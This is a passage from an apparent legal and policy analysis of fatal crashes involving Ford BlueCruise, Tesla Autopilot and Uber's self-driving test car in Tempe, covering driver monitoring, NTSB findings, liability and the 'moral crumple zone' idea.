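- If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning that the driver can feel.
- If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

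A driver can usually end this sequence and restart the five-second timer by looking at the windscreen for a fifth of a second. Slowing the car protects people during the lapse, whereas a lockout like McGee's comes afterwards and is meant to discourage another lapse.

Ford did not design the BlueCruise camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature estimates drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, but it works only while the driver is steering. The car therefore loses this estimate as soon as the driver switches from steering to supervising, a task that tends to make people less alert. The problem extends beyond Ford. In September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress urged the federal safety regulator to act on drivers who fall asleep in Teslas, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

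Other systems estimate drowsiness from how often and how long the eyelids close. False alarms limit what a car can do with such an estimate. Suppose, hypothetically, that drivers are drowsy 1% of the time, and that a detector sounds an alarm in 90% of drowsy minutes and 5% of alert ones. In 10,000 minutes of driving, it would give 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. A manufacturer might accept that rate if the alarm only triggers a chime, but is unlikely to accept it if the alarm makes the car stop on a highway.

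### San Antonio: one second of road in five

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10. He was doing about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone and following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane, possibly because its driver was very drunk. The Honda was in clear view for about twelve seconds, and the driver of a car further ahead had seen it and changed lanes. The Ford hit it without slowing, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

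The camera system stored where he had looked in the last five seconds:

| Direction of gaze | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. No single look at the screen lasted close to five seconds, and each glance at the road restarted the timer. Each look was also shorter than the two-second maximum in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens. Overall, though, he watched the road for only one second in every five.

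Such short glances can be enough when people expect hazards, but a stopped car on a nearly empty interstate is a rare hazard. In laboratory work that NTSB cites, people watching road scenes needed less than half a second to detect most hazards when half the scenes contained one. When only 1% of the scenes did, they missed 57% of the hazards after viewing the scenes briefly.

The driver had also looked away for longer stretches. The car chimed 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after the driver had looked away for five or eight seconds. NTSB says the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but that is slightly too high, because most of the first long look away came before those 30 seconds began. The correct total is at least ten seconds.

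He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road" and did not remember any alerts. He may have believed this, since people don't time their own glances, but the car's record was more reliable than his memory on this point.

The camera's only still picture of him, taken two seconds before impact, is harder to interpret. His left eye appeared closed and his right eye half open, which might suggest drowsiness, though looking at the screen would also have lowered his eyelids. According to the gaze record, he was looking at the screen at that moment, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

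### Philadelphia: eyes forward, phone in hand

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai, and both other drivers died. NTSB estimates the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment.

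The camera system recorded her eyes on the windscreen for all of the last five seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence. Its still picture shows her facing forward with both eyes open, holding a dark object that looks like a phone in her left hand near the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity, so phone use is likely but unconfirmed.

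In November 2024 the investigators tested whether the camera could have missed it. They put a driver of similar height in a parked Mach-E and had him look at various points while technicians read out the zone the system assigned to his gaze. The system assigned his gaze to the instruments when he looked at the top of the steering wheel, but to the windscreen when he looked at a phone he was holding up there. The phone was in his line of sight to the road, but the camera, which faces the driver from the steering column, could not detect anything in the space above the wheel. The test used one driver in a stationary car, so it shows that the mistake is possible but not how often it happens.

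The car chimed 26 seconds before the crash because the driver was looking away, and three seconds later it recorded her eyes as on the road. NTSB infers that she then held the phone where she would get no more alerts. If so, the chime led her to move the phone but not to watch the road.

Even when no phone is involved, looking at the road doesn't prove that a driver is paying attention. A drunk driver can look straight at a hazard and react too late or not at all. A sober driver may see the hazard but expect the car to deal with it, and a camera that tracks gaze can't measure that expectation. In a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, some drivers waited for the car to act even with their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel.

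### What reached Ford

Both cars were part of a data programme that transmitted eyes-off-road alerts to Ford. The last data from the San Antonio car was from six seconds before the crash, yet Ford staff learned of that crash only two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The company learned of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards, from the NTSB. Ford had designed the programme to evaluate BlueCruise, and the transmissions did not include whether the airbags had deployed.

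This is a real example of the uncertainty over Mara's lockout history. Ford's systems collected signs that a particular driver was distracted, but probably no employee knew about them at the time. As with Mara's record, that lack of knowledge would weaken a punitive claim much more than a design claim. Ford also sells hands-free BlueCruise by subscription, so it keeps the kind of continuing control that Smith thought might support a wider duty.

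### The causes, the recommendations and the open investigation

The NTSB attributes both crashes mainly to the drivers, who were distracted because they relied too much on the automation. In Philadelphia, it also cites the driver's impairment and speeding. It lists shortcomings in the cars as contributing causes. In San Antonio, the car could not detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, Ford had not properly connected BlueCruise to a function that adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit.

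The NTSB did not include Ford's driver monitoring in either list of causes, although its investigators criticised the monitoring at length and had listed Tesla's as a contributing cause of Walter Huang's crash. They concluded that Ford's system "would have permitted" phone use in Philadelphia without an alert, but not that a better system would have saved anyone. Like the NTSB's earlier reports, this one cannot be used as evidence in a damages suit, but a victim's lawyers could ask their own experts to study the camera records.

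The NTSB asked Ford to change the driver monitoring in new cars so that it warns about many short glances, distinguishes a look at the road from a look at a phone, and times its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to allow less speeding. It asked NHTSA to require that all Level 2 cars have similar monitoring, keep better crash records, and automatically report crashes to their makers. Ford and NHTSA may decline these recommendations, and the two addressed to Ford would not affect cars already on the road.

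NHTSA opened a defect investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025, when it counted the two fatal crashes and three deaths. The upgraded investigation covers 129,222 vehicles from model years 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. The agency aims to evaluate "drivers' ability to respond to scenarios that exceed system limitations", according to Teslarati's *NHTSA dives deeper into Ford BlueCruise investigation*. By June 2025 it knew of four frontal collisions, two of them fatal, according to its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) to Ford. The investigation appears to be still open, and it has not led to a recall.

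Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 the case still had no trial date, Newsday reported. A conviction would not settle whether Ford shares the blame in a civil case, for the same reason that McGee's admission did not end *Benavides*.

### How drivers adapt

Several studies that NTSB cites tracked people driving on ordinary roads. Drivers used phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, with a Level 2 system on than when they drove manually. Better technology can make this worse. In a four-week field trial by Reagan and colleagues (2025) for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), newer systems steered for longer without interruption than older ones from the same maker, and their drivers spent considerably more time on things other than driving.

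Owners' comfort with treating their systems as fully self-driving also differs by make. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes, the share who felt comfortable doing so ranged from 12% to 52%, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more things besides driving. The answers are self-reported, and buyers of one make may have been more relaxed to begin with. Still, a manufacturer whose customers are at the upper end of that range would struggle to call their inattention unforeseeable.

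Warnings are very common. Mueller and colleagues (2025) studied how drivers adapted over time to a system that required hands on the wheel, and drivers got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average. McGee got one about every ten miles. The counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of warning, but frequent warnings alone probably don't identify a dangerous driver. McGee was probably more unusual for letting so many warnings escalate to a lockout. A maker that used driver records to decide who should lose the feature would do better to count lockouts than warnings.

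Since 2024 the IIHS has rated the safeguards in Level 2 systems. Its tests cover how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the wheel can fool it. The IIHS and *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, although they disagreed about some cars. Ford could use those ratings to argue that it was at least as careful as its competitors. That argument would not rebut a plaintiff who identified a specific, cheap improvement that Ford had left out.

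A maker can also try to keep drivers involved instead of detecting when they stop paying attention. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that when the system yields more easily to the driver's steering, it holds the lane less precisely but drivers stay more engaged. This works only if drivers have their hands on the wheel, so it conflicts with BlueCruise's main attraction, which is hands-free driving.

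### Whether attention turns into fewer crashes

All these studies measured glances, warnings, opinions or other activities, and a design can improve those without preventing crashes. The best-supported link is between long glances away from the road and slow reactions. In a driving-simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared about two and a half seconds away just after the driver looked back at the road. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. The experiment shows why looking away is dangerous, but the participants were driving manually, so it doesn't show whether automation increases the danger.

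A 2024 IIHS study by Cicchino compared the crash rates of Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with those of the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often. NTSB treats this as evidence that Level 2 systems are a convenience and do not necessarily add to safety.

Lawyers on both sides could use that result. If driver assistance prevents no crashes, locking out a careless driver makes the drive less comfortable but no less safe, which supports the lockout in Mara's example. But the study also did not establish that Level 2 cars crash more, although their drivers are more distracted. Perhaps the steady steering makes up for some of the inattention, or perhaps drivers mostly look away when the road is easy. A maker could cite this to support its usual argument that the driver would have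 crashed anyway. However, an average over thousands of cars doesn't establish what happened in one of them. The cars in the study were also from model years 2013 to 2019, well before hands-free BlueCruise.

There is less evidence on the monitoring itself. NTSB bases its call for stricter monitoring on its crash investigations and the research on attention, but cites no study in which stricter monitoring reduced crashes. Its case is reasonable, but it depends on inferring that better attention leads to fewer deaths, and a plaintiff has to make the same inference about a particular crash.

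### A reasonable alternative to BlueCruise

If the Honda driver's family sued Ford and proposed a better monitor, their expert might start with the criteria of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars.

| | BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Many short looks away | No warning | Warning after 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
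| Look at the road that resets the timer | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for the count of short looks |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Ford would object that the design must be judged by what was feasible when it sold the car. The Euro NCAP document that NTSB cites dates from October 2025, and the European Union began requiring distraction warnings in new models only in 2024. But the idea of adding up glances was not new. In 2012, Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan published research on algorithms that predict crash risk from patterns of glances. Ford's car already had the camera and measured each look, so adding a running total would mostly have been a matter of programming.

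False alarms are a better objection. Careful drivers look at mirrors and side windows, which Ford's system doesn't count as attentive, so a running total could count those glances against the driver. If drivers already get reminders every few miles, more reminders may only teach them to respond with the shortest glance that stops the reminder. An expert for the family would need to show that the software could distinguish checking a mirror from reading the screen, perhaps by treating the zones differently.

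Causation is hard to establish in the San Antonio crash. A three-second limit would have made the last chime sound two to five seconds earlier. But when it sounded, the driver still had eight seconds and nearly 880 feet, about twice the distance he needed to react and stop. The running total might also have triggered a warning, unless he had reset it by looking at the road for two seconds. Nobody can tell whether he did, because the camera system kept only the last five seconds of detailed data.

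The family would do better to focus on how easily he could silence the chime. If it had continued until he looked at the road for two full seconds, he would probably have been looking ahead with several hundred feet to spare. He might still not have realised in the dark that the Honda was stopped. But this change would cost little, affect only drivers who have already looked away for too long, and relate directly to what went wrong.

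The Philadelphia families would have a different case, that BlueCruise should have limited the car's speed. Detecting a phone above the wheel might require moving the camera, which means new hardware, and a chime might not have helped the driver, who was drunk. Limiting speed doesn't depend on her attention. The car could already read speed-limit signs and adjust the cruise control, but BlueCruise worked without that function, and drivers who used it could still set a speed 20 mph over the limit. At 45 mph, the Hyundai would have been in view for almost eight seconds instead of five, and NTSB concludes that the collision warning and automatic brakes would have been more likely to help. Ford could hardly call the function infeasible, since it was already in the car. Ford could argue that a drunk driver would have pressed the accelerator or sped without BlueCruise, and a jury would have to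 decide whether that was likely.

The same camera could make Tom's case much stronger. Mara turned around to reach her bag and did not glance back at the road. If her car had had Ford's monitoring, the chime would have sounded after five seconds, when Tom was still nine seconds, or about 660 feet, away. Tom may therefore be able to show that a camera would have prevented the crash. If the car already has the camera, a plaintiff has to show that it was defective.

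### *Umeda v. Tesla* and a mock trial in Japan

On 29 April 2018, a Tesla with Autopilot on was following another car in the fast lane of an expressway in Yokohama, Japan. An earlier crash blocked the lane ahead, and members of a motorcycle group were waiting there for help. When the car in front changed lanes to avoid them, the Tesla accelerated into the scene, killing one rider and injuring two others. A court convicted the driver of negligent driving. According to *The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash caused by a vehicle* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023), the court did not rule on whether Autopilot was defective, because it was unclear whether the obstacle detection had malfunctioned or had reached its limits.

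The dead rider's family sued Tesla in California (*Umeda v. Tesla*). They blamed the crash on inattention, drowsiness and over-reliance on the automation, and argued that the system was defective because it judged a driver's engagement only by hand position. The federal court in San Jose dismissed the case because it thought a Japanese court was a better place to hear it. It also wanted Tesla to accept court papers from Japan, make witnesses available and treat a Japanese judgment as enforceable. So no American court decided whether a monitor that cannot detect drowsiness is defective.

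A committee of Japanese engineers, lawyers and other experts took up the question in a mock trial in December 2022. In the invented case, a driver has been using a hands-on Level 2 system for about two hours. He feels a little sleepy but carries on. The truck ahead suddenly changes lanes, revealing an object on the road. His car no longer detects a vehicle in front, so it speeds up towards the object. He brakes and turns the wheel so sharply that the car overturns. He claims $268,000 from the maker and the dealer for his injuries, the car and an expensive vase.

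A human-factors expert told the mock court that people who monitor a machine can start to miss more after about 30 minutes, and that the unexpected acceleration might have startled the driver into steering too hard. The court accepted that a loss of alertness was natural but found no design defect. The car met the official standards, and the court regarded driver monitoring as a future solution still under discussion. It did find the maker's warnings and instructions defective. It also held that the dealer had not explained the system properly, having only given the driver a document to sign. The court put 60% of the responsibility on the driver and awarded him 40% of his damages, about $107,000. He would have received nothing in an American state that bars claimants who are mostly at fault.

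The judgment is not binding, but it shows how much can depend on what a court considers feasible. Ford was already selling a car with a driver-facing camera in the United States that year. A plaintiff there could have cited that car to counter the claim that monitoring was still in the future, though Ford's camera could not detect drowsiness either. Compliance with official standards would also have counted for less in Florida.

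The finding on warnings fits the invented crash well, because a driver who knows that the car will speed up when the vehicle ahead moves away is less likely to panic when it does. The finding would be harder to apply to the San Antonio crash. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, and the owner's manual does not mention this. The Honda driver's family could call that a serious omission, but they would have to show that the Ford driver would have read a warning and watched the road more closely because of it, and the NTSB thought he already understood what BlueCruise could and could not do.

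## The Uber crash in Tempe: a paid supervisor and the design of supervision

The drivers in the earlier cases were private motorists. A carmaker could warn them or lock them out, but it could not train them, set their hours or dismiss them. Rafaela Vasquez was an Uber employee, paid to sit at the wheel of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, and take over if it made a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking her bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Vasquez had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

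An employer controls more of a human-in-the-loop system than a carmaker does, because it designs the human's job as well as the machine. Uber therefore had fewer excuses than Tesla or Ford if the job was badly designed. Vasquez also had fewer excuses than McGee, because Uber paid her to watch the road.

### From "vehicle" to "bicycle"

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, which could drive by itself around a mapped 11-mile loop. Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times. The federal crash report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

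| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
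| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency |
| about 1 | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Each time its classification of Herzberg changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

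When the software finally predicted a collision that called for hard braking, the car waited one second before it responded. Uber had designed this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and Vasquez time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert her when it began. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within Uber's limits on braking. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow gently in that situation, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

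The one-second delay probably made little difference to the speed of the impact. If the car had braked 1.2 seconds before impact with the maximum force Uber allowed, it would have hit her at very roughly 20 to 25 mph, a speed that pedestrians survive far more often. But Uber also capped how quickly the force could build up, and under that cap the car would have slowed by only a few miles an hour. After the crash, Uber raised the cap fourfold and removed the delay.

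The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from Herzberg. By the distances in the NTSB's report, Vasquez then had about 2.6 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver had 1.9 seconds, which is slightly too strict. Its calculation appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a car braking to a halt covers only about half as much ground in that time as it would at a steady speed.

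The road was dark, Herzberg wore dark clothes, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. Police later put an officer with a bicycle on the same stretch, and a colleague driving the test car could see the officer from 637 feet, though he was going 5 mph and knew where to look. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

A camera facing Vasquez recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where Herzberg died 23 minutes later. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip.

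### Uber's choices

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. That person occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The operator in the Tempe crash also no longer had a colleague in the car who could have spotted the hazard or objected to the television show.

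Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

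Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, which assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing body, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo again either stopped in time or slowed a great deal. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands took priority. The technical problem was real, but Uber could have solved it before putting the car on the road.

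The camera that recorded Vasquez was meant to let managers check on operators, but they seldom watched the footage, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched Vasquez's footage before the crash.

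Uber relied mainly on rules and training to prevent complacency among its operators. They had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. During the three-week course, they practised on a closed track with motorised dummies, some of which simulated pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had left this hazard out of its software and depended on the operators to deal with it on the road, but it had no safety department to assess whether they could.

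The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's light regulation and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. (The median had signs forbidding people to cross, but also a decorative brick path that seemed to invite them to. The city removed the path afterwards.)

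### One prosecution

Tempe is in Maricopa County, which had once run a safety campaign with Uber. The county passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and did not explain why. The letter also recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, as Shepardson and Somerville (2019) reported in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*.

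Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Houck's law journal comment *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. That charge carried at least a year in prison, Scripps News reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Meyer (2019).

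The plea avoided a trial over what Vasquez had been looking at. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyers' claim that the show was playing on her own phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. If that was true, and Uber expected a lone operator to read messages in a moving car, the job itself was partly the cause of her distraction. But she had told federal investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she was using the tablet, and the tablet's log shows that she was not using it.

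The plea also did not settle how far she was responsible for the death. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk, so prosecutors did not have to prove that she had caused the death.

Houck classifies the car as Level 3, while the NTSB thought Uber was aiming for Level 4, at which a car needs no human within the conditions it was designed for. A Level 3 driver may look away until the car requests a takeover, but Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road throughout, as a Level 2 driver must, so neither label would have helped her much.

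### Why the company was harder to prosecute

A crime generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, as Singh and Singh (2025) explain in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*. Both were fairly easy to find in Vasquez's case, because a camera had recorded what she did and she knew the rule against phones. Uber's part in the death was spread over several decisions, including removing the second operator, switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and leaving the footage unwatched. Each had an ordinary business or engineering reason, and perhaps nobody at Uber had considered their combined danger.

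American prosecutors can charge companies, but they must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, usually from what particular employees did and knew. The county attorney gave no reasons, so people outside her office can't tell whether this was the obstacle. Singh and Singh describe a broader theory that would hold a person who programs an automated system liable for crimes that foreseeably follow from it. The theory fits Tempe poorly because it requires a crime by the machine, and the software that mistook a woman for a vehicle had no guilty mind.

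Prosecutors also charged the person at the wheel after the fatal crashes in Philadelphia and Yokohama. They did the same in a 2022 manslaughter case against a California Tesla driver whose car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people. NHPR reported that this was believed to be the first felony case of its kind. Such cases may deter other drivers from looking away, but punishing a driver does not restore a second operator or re-enable automatic braking.

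Civil law can more easily hold a company liable for how it designs a job. Under vicarious liability, an employer generally pays for the harm its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if they were breaking its rules. Herzberg's family could also have argued that Uber itself was negligent, because a careful company would have kept the second operator or watched the footage. A strict product liability claim would have fit less well because Uber had not sold the car. But the reasoning of the risk-utility test would also apply to a negligence claim, with the Volvo's working brakes as the alternative design.

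Vicarious liability also changes what a company gains by blaming the human. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jury had valued the family's loss at $10 million and put 20% of the fault on Herzberg, 50% on Vasquez and 30% on Uber.

| Who was supervising the car | Company pays for its own 30% | Company pays for the supervisor's 50% | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer, as in *Benavides* | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |
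| An employee, as in Tempe | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million |

In *Benavides*, every percentage point of fault that Tesla's lawyers could shift to McGee saved the company money. Uber employed Vasquez, so shifting fault to her would have saved it nothing in a civil case unless it could show that watching television took her outside the scope of her employment. An employer therefore has a strong financial reason to design the job well, provided that victims sue. Because of the settlement, no court decided these questions, and the criminal case was the only public judgment on who was to blame.

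### The moral crumple zone

That is roughly the outcome that worried Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, whose *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) begins with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control over an automated system "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. This protects the technology and the people behind it but harms the nearest operator. News coverage and the structure of the system can produce this arrangement by accident.

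Elish's main examples are older. In 1979 a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators made their mistake because they had the wrong information. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had put up with the clogged filters that started the trouble.

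Vasquez is a weaker example than those operators. She did not need the car's information, because she could see the road in front of her, and she could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering. She took her phone out of her backpack and put it by the console while the car was still parked in Uber's garage, so her distraction that night did not develop gradually over an hour of boredom. Complacency after 73 uneventful laps may explain why she thought this was safe. But dangerous habits often feel safe until something goes wrong, and the prosecutor had a point in telling the court that she had "one job and one job only".

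Her conduct was therefore a wrong in its own right, but the crash probably required a design failure too. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and so would Volvo's automatic emergency braking if it had been active. Blaming her did not hide Uber's failures, which the NTSB described in detail and Uber mostly addressed. Bruce Landsberg, an NTSB board member, wrote that the company had also grown complacent and had dropped the second operator because the tests were going so well.

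Elish's idea describes the penalties better than the facts of the crash. Uber paid a settlement and left Arizona, but no official body found it liable. Vasquez lost her job and has a criminal record. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was a matter of "when" with only one employee in the car.

A more careful operator, with no phone, would be a better test of the idea. Suppose the car does something odd, and she looks down to note it on the tablet, as Uber has asked her to do as soon as it is safe. She thinks the road is clear, but the note takes three seconds, and Herzberg steps into the lane. That operator would have done what the job required and might still have faced a police investigation. Uber can more fairly be criticized for a design that had every operator look down at the tablet several times a shift than for anything about Vasquez's television show.

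Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) take a position close to Elish's in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that people who supervise Level 2 cars are vulnerable in much the same way as pedestrians, because they remain responsible for the car without the information, training and control needed to manage its risks. Their argument fits McGee, who had received no training, better than Vasquez, who had received three weeks of it.

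Their review also includes a study of 26 safety drivers by Chu and colleagues (2023), which suggests that supervisors are not always idle. These drivers coped with faulty software by braking early, taking over before they had to and sharing tips with colleagues. Good operators can make a poor system look better than it is, which may lead the company to conclude that it needs fewer of them.

Mukherjee and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Rachum-Twaig and Perl to create a legal role of "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the system gave adequate alerts and information. Under this rule, Vasquez could have pointed out that the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The rule seems right for someone the designers have told to wait for an alert. It would be too generous to someone whose job was to notice what the software missed, because a system cannot warn about a hazard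 it has not recognised.

### What the human is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) examine the rules that put people into such systems. They found that regulators worried about an algorithm often require a human somewhere in the process. More than forty US government policies now do so. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A human and a machine affect each other, so the pair can have faults that neither has alone. The lists leave out this interaction and suggest that a machine's weakness disappears once a human with the matching strength joins it.

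In Uber's test program, Vasquez and the car each served as the other's backup. The engineers could justify suppressing the brakes because Vasquez was there to act, and she could relax because the car drove so well.

Adding a person can leave a system worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the driving software misses one hazard in 1,000, and that all failures are independent. A separate braking system would catch nine out of ten of those misses. A human supervisor would catch all of them when looking at the road, but looks away a third of the time.

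| Backup to the software | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Human only | 1 in 3,000 |
| Braking system only | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both | 1 in 30,000 |

Adding the human improves the system as long as the brakes stay on. If the company hires the human and switches off the brakes, more than three times as many hazards get through as with the brakes alone. The independence assumption may also overstate the benefit of having both, because a supervisor who knows the brakes are good may look away more.

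Crootof and colleagues ask regulators to decide first what role the human should serve. They list nine, and Vasquez had several at once.

| Role | Purpose of the human | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice and fix the system's mistakes | Yes, her main task |
| Resilience | Keep things safe when the system fails | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | No |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | No |
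| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Yes, in effect |
| Stand-in | Show that a human is involved | Yes, for the state |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No, she had to be quick |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | No |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Partly, by noting events for the engineers |

Some of these roles conflicted. Vasquez had to watch the road to correct the car's mistakes, but she had to look at a tablet to note events. Other roles required very little of her. Seventeen days before the crash, Arizona's governor had issued an order that required companies to send the state a written statement about safety only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Vasquez's presence was enough to exempt Uber from that requirement, whether or not she watched the road.

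Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the human and machine as one system, drawing on how engineers design railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Such regulation would cover the technology, the limits of human attention and the organisation around both. Meg Leta Jones had similarly argued some years earlier that the law should treat people and automation as interdependent.

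In July 2018, partly because of the Tempe crash, Pennsylvania advised companies testing above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a lone operator extra training. That guidance linked the number of people to the speed of the car, whereas the rules in Arizona's order depended only on whether somebody was inside. But Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, and the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether any state's rules had made testing safer.

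Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to the people outside it who design and deploy the system, partly because contracts between companies can distance those people from the harm and make its source hard to trace. Vicarious liability already moves most of the civil cost from employees like Vasquez to the company. The proposal would change more for customers like McGee, because the maker pays nothing for their share of the fault. It would also weaken a driver's financial reason to watch the road, although a driver who could die in a crash would still have reason to watch.

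### Four questions about a supervisor's job

These arguments and the crash report suggest four questions about any system that depends on a human supervisor. A company can answer them before anyone is hurt, and a plaintiff's expert can ask them in a lawsuit.

- Can a person do the task for as long as the job requires?
- Is there enough time to act?
- Does anyone measure how well the person is doing it?
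- Who acts on the measurement?

Uber let operators drive for up to ten hours a day, with a break after at most four and a half. They were supposed to watch the road the whole time with their hands hovering over the wheel, though they rarely had to do anything. Research on complacency suggests that few people could do this alone for a whole shift. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and cut time in the driver's seat to four hours, with a break after two. A second operator might have saved Herzberg, but shorter hours would not have, because Vasquez had been on public roads for only 39 minutes.

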